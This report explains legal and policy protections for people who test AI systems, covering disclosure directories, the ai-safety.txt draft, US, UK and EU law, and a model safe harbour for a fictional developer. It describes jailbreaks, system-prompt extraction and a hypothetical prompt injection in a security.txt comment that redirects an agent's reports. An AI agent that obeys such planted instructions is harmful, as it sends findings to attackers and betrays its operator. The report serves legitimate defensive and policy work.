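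The conditions may also be spread over several documents. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* lists six that apply to its bounty programme, including the legal safe harbour, terms and conditions, rules of engagement and a disclosure policy. A finder who read only the safe harbour page could easily miss an important rule.

The word "safe" is ambiguous as well. The project disclose.io, which promotes safe harbours for security research, used to record only whether a programme had safe-harbour language. In *The disclose.io Maturity Model*, it explains that this hid large differences between programmes, and it now grades them on six levels:

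| Level | What the organisation has | What a researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No contact and no policy | No way to report |
| 1 | A contact, such as a security.txt file | Someone to write to |
| 2 | A public policy and a reporting channel | A described process, but no legal protection |
| 3 | A promise not to take legal action | Protection for reporting, but not clearly for testing |
| 4 | Explicit authorisation, with exceptions from anti-hacking laws | Protection for testing within scope |
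| 5 | Level 4 plus a disclosure timeline | A date by which to expect a fix |

For someone planning a test, the most important distinction is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, a company promises not to pursue a person who reports a flaw, and it could fairly describe that policy as "true". A tester could then read "true" as permission to look for flaws, which the company never gave.

The six levels still leave out things that an AI tester needs to know. None covers whether a developer will suspend the tester's account. A level 4 programme might also protect someone who attacks a login page but not someone who tests the model's safeguards, if only the login page is in scope. A link to the terms, with no true-or-false value beside it, is less convenient for software but avoids reducing these details to a yes or no.

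### Directories of policies

Several services already collect this information in a form that software can use. According to *The disclose.io Maturity Model*, the project's directory has thousands of entries, each with a level from the table. The data comes from volunteers and software that searches the internet for security.txt files and similar records. Anyone can propose a correction.

The same project runs a lookup service that finds the reporting contact for a website, software package, app or piece of hardware. Its description in *Feedback wanted* does not list AI models as something users can look up, so someone with a downloaded model would have to search for its repository or the company behind it. The project acknowledges that the main risk of such services is that a wrong contact built into a tool stays wrong for everyone who uses it, whereas people who look up a contact by hand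 usually notice a mistake.

Old copies are one source of such mistakes. In March 2026, FireBounty's *anthropic.com* (2023), an entry in a directory of 176,669 policies, still showed a version of Anthropic's file that had expired at the end of 2025. In May, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and told finders to use its bug bounty or a new form. Anthropic's own file lists the new form, but any tool that relied on the FireBounty copy would have offered a different one.

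Directories may also simplify what they collect. A September 2026 entry called *Microsoft (bounty programs)* shows one contact and one policy link, to the safe harbour, whereas Microsoft's 2024 file had two contacts and three policies. Microsoft had changed the file's expiry date and encryption key by then, so it may have shortened the file itself, or the directory may display only some of the lines. The entry is also labelled "Partial Safe Harbor", but the label doesn't show which of Microsoft's conditions led to it.

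Bounty platforms hold more detailed data. HackerOne lets software retrieve a programme's policy text and a structured list of what is in scope, and check whether the programme is accepting reports and has adopted HackerOne's standard safe-harbour wording. The *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) from pwnkit, an automated security-testing tool, covers these records for 590 programmes, of which 171 (29 per cent) were flagged as having adopted that wording.

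The scope lists were less dependable. Of the 292 programmes that paid rewards, 23 gave software no usable targets, because 17 lists were empty and the other six contained only entries of type "other". pwnkit found that the real scope was in the written policy. Software that relies on the lists would have to skip these companies or guess at the scope and risk breaking the rules. Lantern's Scope field would have the same problem if its staff updated the policy but not the data file.

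### Automated testers

AI agents that test systems and report their findings may have less need for new fields, because a language model can read prose, while a conventional program needs each fact on a labelled line. An agent given xAI's file, for example, would probably find safety@x.ai easily. Developers might therefore do better to write clear policies than to invent new fields.

Reading prose is less predictable, though, and it exposes agents to prompt injection. Someone who takes over Lantern's website could add a comment to security.txt that tells visiting agents to send their findings to a different address. A conventional program would ignore the comment, but an agent might obey it. An agent's operator can reduce this risk by having a person check the address before the agent sends anything.

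Agents also need to know something that neither version of Lantern's file covers, which is whether automated testing is allowed. The makers of pwnkit searched the 590 HackerOne policies for wording about automation:

| Policy on automated testing | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Prohibits it | 131 |
| Discourages it or urges caution | 198 |
| Does not mention it | 259 |
| Explicitly allows it, with a rate limit | 2 |

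These figures are rough. A program sorted the policies by searching for keywords and phrases, the underlying data is private, and the makers of a testing tool have an interest in the result. The audit is also dated 6 May 2026 but describes an 11 May change to HackerOne's rules as if it had already happened. Even so, explicit permission is probably uncommon. According to pwnkit, HackerOne's revised rules make each programme's restrictions on automation binding, and silence does not count as consent.

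Many of the policies allow some low-volume automation, so a true-or-false field would be too crude here as well. An agent testing Lantern's assistant would need the request limit and the account it may use. Lantern could put both in its scope file, where software could enforce them. This may be the most practical use for machine-readable policy data, because a rate limit is a number and doesn't require legal interpretation.

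### The ai-safety.txt proposal

*The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026) proposes a text file that a website would place in its .well-known folder for AI agents to read. The file is meant to help an agent decide how warily to treat the site's pages, which may contain prompt injections, although its name suggests it might solve the problems above. It is modelled on robots.txt, which sites use to tell search engines and other automated visitors which pages to avoid.

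The file has six fields, all optional:

| Field | What the site's owner declares |
|---|---|
| AI-Safe | That the content meets the proposal's definition of safe for agents |
| Injection-Protected | That it has hardened its content against prompt injections |
| Consistent-Rendering | That people and agents receive the same content |
| Contact | Where to report a security problem or abuse |
| Attestation | Where to find an outside record that supports the claims |
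| Last-Verified | When someone last checked the declaration |

The first version, dated 6 July 2026, defined AI-Safe as a claim that the content was safe for agents to consume. In a second version on 22 July, Fane narrowed it to a claim that the owner has written or reviewed the content and does not intend to harm agents. A forum cannot make that claim about posts it has not reviewed. A security researcher's site could make it while displaying real prompt injections as examples, if it sets Injection-Protected to "false". An agent that checked only the AI-Safe line could therefore read "true" and then encounter a working attack on the page.

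Site owners make all these claims about themselves, so a hostile owner can lie. Fane therefore forbids agents from lowering their defences because of the file. Consistent-Rendering is the easiest claim to check, because an agent can request a page once as a person's browser would and once as an agent, then compare the results. To check the others, it needs a record from an outside verifier it already trusts. It is unclear how much even an honest "true" helps an agent that must remain just as careful after reading it.

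The proposal has little to do with reporting flaws in AI systems. If Lantern published an ai-safety.txt, the file would describe the pages on lantern.example, not the behaviour of Lantern's models. The Contact field overlaps with security.txt, but the proposal doesn't cover permission to test, scope, report formats or publication. A student who found a jailbreak would still need security.txt and the disclosure policy.

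The proposal also has no official standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF's document tracker listed Fane's first version as an individual submission with no publication stream, meaning no part of the IETF had adopted it. The second version expires on 23 January 2027.

Fane points to two related efforts. A draft for a file called ai.txt covers usage preferences, licensing and policy, and a vocabulary from the IETF's AI Preferences working group lets a site state whether AI systems may use its content for purposes such as training or indexing. Both are meant for companies that collect web content, and neither provides a place to report flaws.

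## The laws and contracts a tester may break, and the exceptions in force

A student who tests the chat assistant of Lantern, the invented developer, risks a criminal charge, a lawsuit and the loss of her account. Different people decide on each. Lantern can close her account even if a prosecutor declines to charge her, and it has no power to excuse her from a crime.

### The main US anti-hacking law

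The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it an offence to access a computer "without authorization", and in some cases to "exceed authorized access". The Act carries both criminal and civil penalties, according to the law firm Kaufman & Canoles in *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*. Federal prosecutors can therefore bring charges, and a company that suffers losses can sue.

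For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service exceeded authorised access under the CFAA. The Supreme Court narrowed the offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate had not violated the CFAA, despite his improper motive, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can put part of a computer off limits.

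In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced a charging policy that for the first time directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The full text is the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. The policy helps testers in two ways, and most press coverage discussed only one of them.

The less well-known part, on terms of service, applies to everyone, not only researchers. Prosecutors will not charge a person with exceeding authorised access unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person entered one that was always closed to them. Breaking the terms of a web service that anyone can join, free or paid, does not meet that test. The department's examples include embellishing a dating profile and using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them.

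If the student uses her own account to get Lantern's assistant to misbehave, she has probably broken the terms, but she hasn't entered anyone else's part of the system. If she uses a prompt injection to retrieve another customer's conversations, she has probably entered that customer's part of the system, and the department gives access to someone else's account as an example of what it may still prosecute.

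The famous part is the protection for research. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. It took its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The definition has three conditions:

- The person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith.
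- She works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- She uses what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of the people who use them.

Looking for holes in order to extort the owner does not count, whatever the person calls it.

The first condition is the difficult one for AI testing. A prompt injection that lets an outsider run code is plainly a security flaw. But the student might instead want to know whether the assistant gives worse mortgage advice to people with certain surnames. If it does, that is a flaw, perhaps a serious one, but nobody has broken into anything. The definition mentions "safety" only in the condition on how she uses her results, and she must satisfy all three conditions. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy see the same gap for research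 on discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy, copyright infringement and synthetic intimate images.

The bias researcher may not need the research protection, because the rule on terms of service already covers someone who only types questions into her own account. The gap in that protection matters more when a test crosses a technical boundary or the company has told her to stop. The department will treat her as unauthorised once she has received and understood an unambiguous written order to stop.

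Neither protection is a right, because the policy is guidance for federal prosecutors and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy also has no effect on civil claims under the Act. Lantern could still sue, though it would have to argue that *Van Buren* does not defeat its claim.

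After the copyright decision of October 2024, Geiger and Chopra wrote that the Justice Department was exploring protections under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. Its charging policy has not changed since then. A copy from May 2026 is still dated May 2022 and does not mention AI.

### The ban on getting round access controls

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* explains the rulemaking procedure by distinguishing breaking a lock, which section 1201 covers, from copying, which ordinary copyright law covers. Anyone injured by the circumvention can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if it was wilful and for commercial or private financial gain.

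Congress expected the ban to catch some legitimate activities, so every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Register's recommendation, can exempt particular uses for the next three years. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses during that period.

One of these exemptions covers good-faith security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner or operator. It therefore gives little protection to someone testing a model on Lantern's servers without Lantern's permission.

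### The 2024 request for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for a new exemption for people researching bias in generative AI models, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). He took little further part, but HackerOne, the start-up OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, wanted the exemption to include other harmful or undesirable outputs. A group of academics supported them. The proposal ended up covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems of all kinds.

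The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner stressed the value of such research in letters. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, backed an exemption.

The opponents were an app-industry association, two bodies that license copy protection for discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. The disc licensors feared that an exemption for AI systems would cover any Blu-ray player with an AI feature. The opponents also argued that the researchers' real problem was the services' terms of use, which the Copyright Office cannot waive.

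The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely accepted that last argument and recommended refusal. She first narrowed the question to generative AI systems used over the internet, because nobody had shown that section 1201 hindered researchers who ran downloadable models on their own machines. She considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. But an exemption would help only if section 1201 was blocking the research, and after examining the three barriers the researchers had described, she found that it probably wasn't.

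| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why the Register thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account logins | Opening a new account after a ban, or using a colleague's | Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without authorisation. Hacking the login could be. |
| Rate limits | Spacing out requests, changing internet address, opening another account | A rate limit does not work like a lock with a key. It requires users to hold back, and a researcher who spaces out her requests is complying with it. |
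| Safeguards on the model | Jailbreak prompts, or further training that weakens the safeguards | A nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through without any key, and nothing showed that the system processes a jailbreak differently from other prompts. |

The U.S. Copyright Office also found no example of a project abandoned for fear of section 1201. Because Perlmutter doubted that a claim would succeed at all, she wanted more concrete evidence than general statements about a chilling effect, though she did not require a lawsuit or a threatening letter. She added that an exemption might do harm by implying that researchers outside its terms were breaking the law when they probably were not.

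The NTIA agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits. It disagreed about one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. The NTIA considers extracting that text circumvention because the developer has trained the model to withhold it. This is probably the best argument for applying section 1201 to a jailbreak, because the tester has obtained an identifiable piece of hidden text.

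If Perlmutter would not grant a new exemption, the NTIA wanted her to read the existing one for security research more broadly, so that biased or infringing output could itself count as a security flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for that change. The Justice Department borrowed its definition of research from her office, so a broader reading would also have given bias researchers something to cite to a federal prosecutor.

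The Librarian adopted her recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was based on what section 1201 covers and was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

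### Why some called the refusal a partial win

Geiger and Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy told AI testers that they had "cause to celebrate". If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for using a jailbreak prompt or opening a second account, she can now cite several pages from the Copyright Office explaining why the claim would probably fail. But Geiger and Chopra also wrote that good-faith AI research still had no clear legal safe harbour, and that breaking encryption for non-security research probably remained illegal.

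Geiger had argued for the exemption at the hearings on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, which had also asked the Office to confirm that these techniques were lawful. Geiger and Chopra's summary is a little more confident than Perlmutter's analysis. She wrote that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply on the evidence before her, and courts do not have to follow her. Geiger and Chopra also list prompt injection among the cleared techniques, but her analysis concerned jailbreak prompts and further training, so it may not protect a tester who plants instructions for somebody else's assistant to read.

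An exemption would also have helped less than its supporters hoped, because it would have lifted one prohibition and left the CFAA and the terms of service unchanged. Perlmutter signalled that better evidence might not be enough next time. She had "significant reservations" about authorising work on other people's servers, partly because heavy use of a generative model costs its operator money.

The U.S. Copyright Office is now preparing the rules for 2027 to 2030. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* records a notice of 28 October 2026 in which the Register proposes to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The exemption for security research should therefore continue. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters' evidence is due by 7 December 2026. Its overview does not list the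 subjects of all ten, so AI research may or may not be among them. In 2024 Perlmutter invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them, and suggested that Congress might wish to act.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

The most likely penalty for testing a model is account suspension. A developer that thinks a user has broken its terms can suspend her account within minutes, without going to court and often without offering an appeal. It could in principle also sue for breach of contract. No general statute exempts researchers from these terms, so their protection depends on what each developer has promised.

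The copyright proceeding produced some of the clearest examples. *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main experiment and kept a smaller test of it short, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspensions. The image service Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting its reproduction of copyrighted film images. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

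Many other researchers tested commercial models without reported trouble. The *MasterKey* team itself did so with chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and the U.S. Copyright Office counted this against the claim that testers face serious obstacles. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers who lost their accounts before finishing a study would have no paper to cite.

The academics told the Copyright Office that some researchers might avoid safety testing altogether because suspension would cut off an account they need for other work. According to a paper they submitted, independent evaluation had concentrated on Meta's downloadable models because researchers can run them on their own computers without risking account termination. If that is right, account rules affect which companies' models outsiders examine, and the most widely used models may get less scrutiny than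 those that are easiest to download.

### Material that is unlawful whatever the motive

For a few kinds of material, having the output is itself a crime. The clearest case is sexual imagery of children. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and neither a research purpose nor the developer's consent is a defence. Lawyers sometimes loosely call this strict liability, but the US offences do require that the person knew what she had.

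Federal law provides a narrow defence to the charge of possession for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly and in good faith destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This may help a tester who comes across such an image by accident, but it does not allow her to search for one, or to save the image as proof and send it to the developer.

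The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that the security exemption might not let researchers test for harmful outputs such as synthetic child abuse material. Even if the Council had won, its exemption would not have changed the criminal law. A tester can use lawful substitutes to examine how well a model's safeguards work, and leave tests involving child abuse material to people with specific legal authority.

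In the UK, making a child sexual abuse image is a crime even if a computer generated it. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images. The proposal covers only approved bodies, so an independent student could not rely on it.

Under section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, it can also be an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Motive matters here, because the Act allows a reasonable excuse and names academic research and journalism as examples. A university team that draws weapons instructions out of a chatbot could probably rely on that defence, but a hobbyist would have to persuade a court that her excuse was reasonable.

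### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to gain access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors enforce it, and the Act gives companies no separate right to sue. The United States has a published charging policy that explicitly rules out a case based on a breach of a website's conditions, but the UK does not.

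Access is unauthorised under the Act if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". It is unclear whether a jailbreak meets this definition. Lantern has agreed to let the student send messages to its assistant, so a defence lawyer would say that she did nothing else. A prosecutor might reply that Lantern never consented to messages designed to defeat its safeguards.

The High Court accepted a similar limit on consent in *DPP v Lennon* (2006). A teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer, and the court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover a flood of emails meant to disrupt its system. That case concerned a different offence, impairing a computer, and a few hundred non-disruptive requests to a chatbot are very different from five million emails. But it suggests that public access to a system is not a complete defence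 in English law, especially for automated testing.

At the end of 2025 the Act had no defence for good-faith security research. The Home Office had been reviewing the law since 2021, and security firms had campaigned for a defence throughout. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. If Parliament enacts one in those words, someone will have to decide whether a biased or rude answer from an AI system is a vulnerability, as in the United States.

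### Belgium and Portugal

The European Union has no common protection for finders. Its 2022 directive on network security, known as NIS2, encourages member states to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability but lets them choose how. Belgium and Portugal have each enacted a protection that does not require the finder to get permission first.

In February 2023, Belgium introduced protection from prosecution for people who find and report vulnerabilities, and it later moved this protection into the law that implements NIS2. To qualify, the finder must have no fraudulent purpose or intention to cause harm, and must do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the vulnerability. She must send a short notice to the organisation responsible and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of finding it, and a full report must follow within 72 hours. She may not publish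 the vulnerability without the Centre's agreement.

Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt people whose only aim is to identify vulnerabilities they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They must report what they find at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and may not use phishing, malware, stolen passwords or attacks that overload a service. They also may not seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay, so the exemption may not cover a freelance tester hoping for a bug bounty. They have ten days after the vulnerability is fixed to delete any data they obtained, but it may be unclear when a jailbreak has been fixed.

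Both countries protect people who find vulnerabilities, which NIS2 defines as weaknesses or flaws that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak that exposes customer data should qualify. One that only produces offensive text might qualify on a generous reading, since EU law defines cyber threats partly by the harm they can do to a system's users. Biased mortgage advice that a system gives without being provoked looks harder to fit into the definition. Both exemptions are also national, so they do not protect a Belgian student who tests a server in California from an American prosecutor. They also do not stop a developer from closing her account.

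### What the EU's code promises evaluators

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, comes closer to what AI testers have asked for. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to makers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent external evaluators free access to these models, and to take no "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing or for publishing what they find. That wording covers both lawsuits and suspended accounts, while none of the statutes above covers both. It also extends beyond security flaws, because the testing is meant to assess systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

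The promise has conditions. Evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety;
- use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others;
- ignore the developer's published disclosure procedure.

The last condition also binds the developer, because the code limits what that procedure may contain. A developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. This limit is close to the 45 calendar days that CERT/CC allows, and it is unusually definite for AI companies.

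The main weakness is the limit on who counts as an evaluator. The promise appears among the rules for people to whom a developer has given access, and developers publish the criteria for choosing them. It probably doesn't cover a student who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary account. The code also gives evaluators no procedure for enforcing the promise themselves, although the European Commission supervises compliance with the AI Act and has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

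By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI had signed the code, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. A tester outside Europe could reasonably cite the promise to a signatory, but the company may not apply it to work unconnected with the EU.

### One limerick under every rule

Suppose the student opens her own account with Lantern and spends an evening trying a jailbreak that makes the assistant write a rude limerick about a fictional adult. She makes 200 attempts by hand, stays within the rate limit, sees nobody else's data and reports the result to Lantern the next morning. Whether this is allowed differs by rule, and the European entries assume that she lives in the country concerned.

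| Rule | Her position | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Federal charging policy points clearly against a case, because she used her own account and broke only the terms. A civil claim looks weak but is possible. | Reading another user's chats, or continuing after a clear written order to stop |
| Section 1201 | On the Register's reasoning, she has circumvented nothing. | Hacking the login, or perhaps extracting the system prompt |
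| Lantern's terms | She has probably broken them, and Lantern can suspend her. | Automating the attempts |
| Unlawful material | The limerick is lawful to write and keep. | Asking for anything that is a crime to possess |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Unclear, because it depends on how far Lantern's consent extends. A prosecution seems very unlikely. | Flooding the service with requests |
| Belgian law | Protected if the limerick reveals a vulnerability, which is doubtful, and if she also notifies the national centre in time. | Publishing without the centre's agreement |
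| Portuguese law | The same doubt applies, and she must also tell the national centre at once. | Testing in the hope of payment |
| EU code | Probably no protection, even if Lantern has signed, because it did not give her access as an evaluator. | Ignoring Lantern's disclosure procedure, if it does accept her as one |

Suppose Lantern suspends her account and she opens another to check whether the jailbreak still works. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, that is still not circumvention. The Justice Department might see it differently if Lantern's suspension notice clearly stated that she could no longer use the service, because she would then have no authorisation left. Either way, Lantern can ban her again.

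Written permission before testing would change most of these answers, because authorisation is central to both the CFAA and the UK Act, and Lantern can waive its own terms. Only the rules on unlawful material would stay the same.

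## What a safe harbour has to contain

Lantern could give every tester written permission at once by publishing a legal safe harbour. Many software companies already do this for security research. The disclose.io project, which grades companies' policies, publishes a free template called *Safe Harbor* that any organisation can attach to its own disclosure policy. But the template protects "vulnerability research", which may not cover a student who gets an AI assistant to write an obscene limerick.

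### The 2024 proposal for AI researchers

In March 2024, 23 researchers proposed a broader kind of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). They compared the policies of seven AI developers and asked all developers to make two promises to outside testers. One of the researchers was Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney banned.

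| Developer | Legal safe harbour in early 2024 | Appeal after a suspension | Known to have suspended researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, some model safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | No | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but it allowed stress testing | No | No |
| Google | None | No | No |
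| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the paper, although the paper still described the new wording as unclear about which activities it protected. Anthropic and Meta protected people looking for ordinary security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and Meta also covered attempts to extract training data from its Llama 2 model. At least six of the seven developers banned jailbreaking in their terms. It is unclear whether Google had a safe harbour, because the paper's main text mentions it among companies that did, but the appendix records none.

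The evidence about suspensions is thin. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, and their account relies on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledge that these conversations leave out people who were too worried to start. Their account shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. They also say that researchers may choose milder tests over more important ones because they don't know how a company will react.

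Longpre and colleagues objected to the existing safe harbours mainly because Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher could follow every rule, publish something that embarrassed the company, and then learn that it no longer considered her work good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues called removing this power the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

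Researchers have proposed a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical safe harbour against account suspensions. Both would cover any flaw in a system, including any output that the developer's usage policy forbids. An open letter asked companies for both protections, accompanied by a summary from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, and that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them.

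### A model text for Lantern

Lantern's safe harbour could have ten clauses. The wording below is an illustration, not a lawyer's draft.

| Clause | Lantern's promise or condition |
|---|---|
| People | This promise covers anyone who follows the conduct rules below. |
| Systems | It covers every AI system that Lantern owns or controls. |
| Flaws | It covers research into security vulnerabilities and any other unexpected behaviour of our models, including output that our usage policy forbids. |
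| Authorisation | We authorise this research under anti-hacking laws. We will not sue you or report you to the police for it, or bring a claim for bypassing our technical protections. |
| Terms of service | Where our terms forbid this research, we waive them for that purpose. |
| Accounts | We will not suspend your account for this research. If we do so by mistake, an independent reviewer will decide your appeal within 30 days. |
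| Outside lawsuits | If someone else takes legal action against you, we will confirm that you had our permission. |
| Conduct | Use only your own accounts, do not disrupt our service, stop if you reach other people's data, and report what you find promptly. Follow our disclosure policy before you publish. |
| Disputes | If we disagree about whether you acted in good faith, we will not decide the matter alone. |
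| Changes | If we change this promise, the old version still applies to research you have already done. |

### People, systems and flaws

A company that protects only the researchers it has selected leaves everyone else at legal risk. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join the company's access programmes, and some outsiders never received a reply to their applications. A safe harbour can avoid this by defining the research it protects and covering whoever does it. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which companies on its platform can adopt, treats all "Good Faith AI Research" as authorised.

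Without the clause on systems, the student might assume that Lantern's permission extends to a supplier whose software is connected to the assistant. HackerOne limits the promise to an AI system "owned or controlled by us". A web address does not always show who owns a system, and Anthropic excludes systems run by other companies even if they have an Anthropic domain name.

The clause on flaws is the one companies most need to rewrite for AI. In a June 2026 copy of its disclosure policy, Anthropic excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Red-teaming means imitating an attacker to find weaknesses. If Lantern had a similar exclusion, the student would have more protection for attacking the login page than for asking for a limerick. Longpre and colleagues tied the scope to the usage policy because a safety tester has to request forbidden output to learn whether the model will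 produce it.

### Legal permission

Anthropic promises that it "will not pursue any legal action" against researchers who qualify. The disclose.io *Safe Harbor* template also describes the research as "Authorized concerning any applicable anti-hacking laws". That authorisation matters most when someone other than the company brings the case. The US and UK anti-hacking laws depend heavily on consent, so a prosecutor would find it harder to call the student's access unauthorised if Lantern had publicly authorised it.

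GitHub, which hosts software projects, has one of the more specific legal safe harbours. A June 2026 copy authorises research under the main US anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws and California's computer-crime law. GitHub also promises not to "send notice to law enforcement" about accidental or good-faith violations. Without that clause, a company could keep its promise not to sue and still report the researcher to the police.

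Giving authorisation may also benefit the company. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, so clear authorisation may help a company show that a researcher's test was not a data breach it had to report.

The student also needs an exemption from Lantern's own terms. Otherwise Lantern would invite her to test the safeguards in one document and forbid it in another, and could rely on whichever suited it. GitHub says "we waive those restrictions" where its terms would restrict research under its bounty programme. The waiver has to be limited to such research, or a researcher could claim that it covered everything else she did with her account.

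Longpre and colleagues mention that OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. This is weak evidence that OpenAI would sue a researcher, since it was defending itself. But a tester who reads about the case might still reasonably want written permission.

### Keeping the account open

Lantern could honour every legal promise and still end the student's research by closing her account. Neither GitHub nor Anthropic promises in its safe harbour to keep researchers' accounts open, and disclose.io's template has no such clause. Longpre and colleagues drafted one and suggested two ways to make it work. Under their clause, a developer would make "all reasonable efforts to not penalize user accounts" used for good-faith research.

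A developer could let universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers. Each institution would receive its own access keys and answer for their misuse. This would reduce the developer's power to exclude critics, unless it worked only with friendly institutions. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

Alternatively, researchers could register their plans with the developer, giving their names, institutions, access keys, dates and the sensitive topics they expected to test. If the developer's monitoring flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the registered plan. A researcher who still lost her account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and receive a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

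This scheme would protect fewer people than the legal promise. Staff would check, among other things, whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised research institution, so a hobbyist might be safe from a lawsuit and still lose her account. Someone who discovered a jailbreak by accident might also lose her account, because she would have no registered plan.

Developers can also use simpler methods to recognise testers. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 require researchers to use an email address supplied by HackerOne and to label their requests with their HackerOne username. This should make testing traffic easier to identify, although Anthropic doesn't promise to exempt the researchers' accounts from enforcement.

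### When someone else takes legal action

A flaw in Lantern's assistant might expose another company's data, and that company could sue the student even if Lantern was happy with her work. The disclose.io template would commit Lantern to "take steps to make it known" that she followed its policy. Without such a clause, Lantern could stay silent about the permission it had given her.

Longpre and colleagues describe their proposal as "indemnifying" public interest research, but the clause they drafted only commits a developer to make the researcher's good faith known. That is much less than paying for her defence. GitHub explicitly refuses to defend or indemnify researchers, so it will not cover their legal costs or losses.

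GitHub has a further protection that would be useful for AI flaws. Before sharing the contents of a report with another company it affects, GitHub tells the researcher and obtains that company's written promise not to take legal action. It won't reveal her identity without her written permission. A jailbreak that works on eight chatbots has to be reported to several developers, any of which might object to how the researcher found it. The drawback is delay, because each company's lawyers would have to agree before its engineers saw the report.

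### What the researcher has to do

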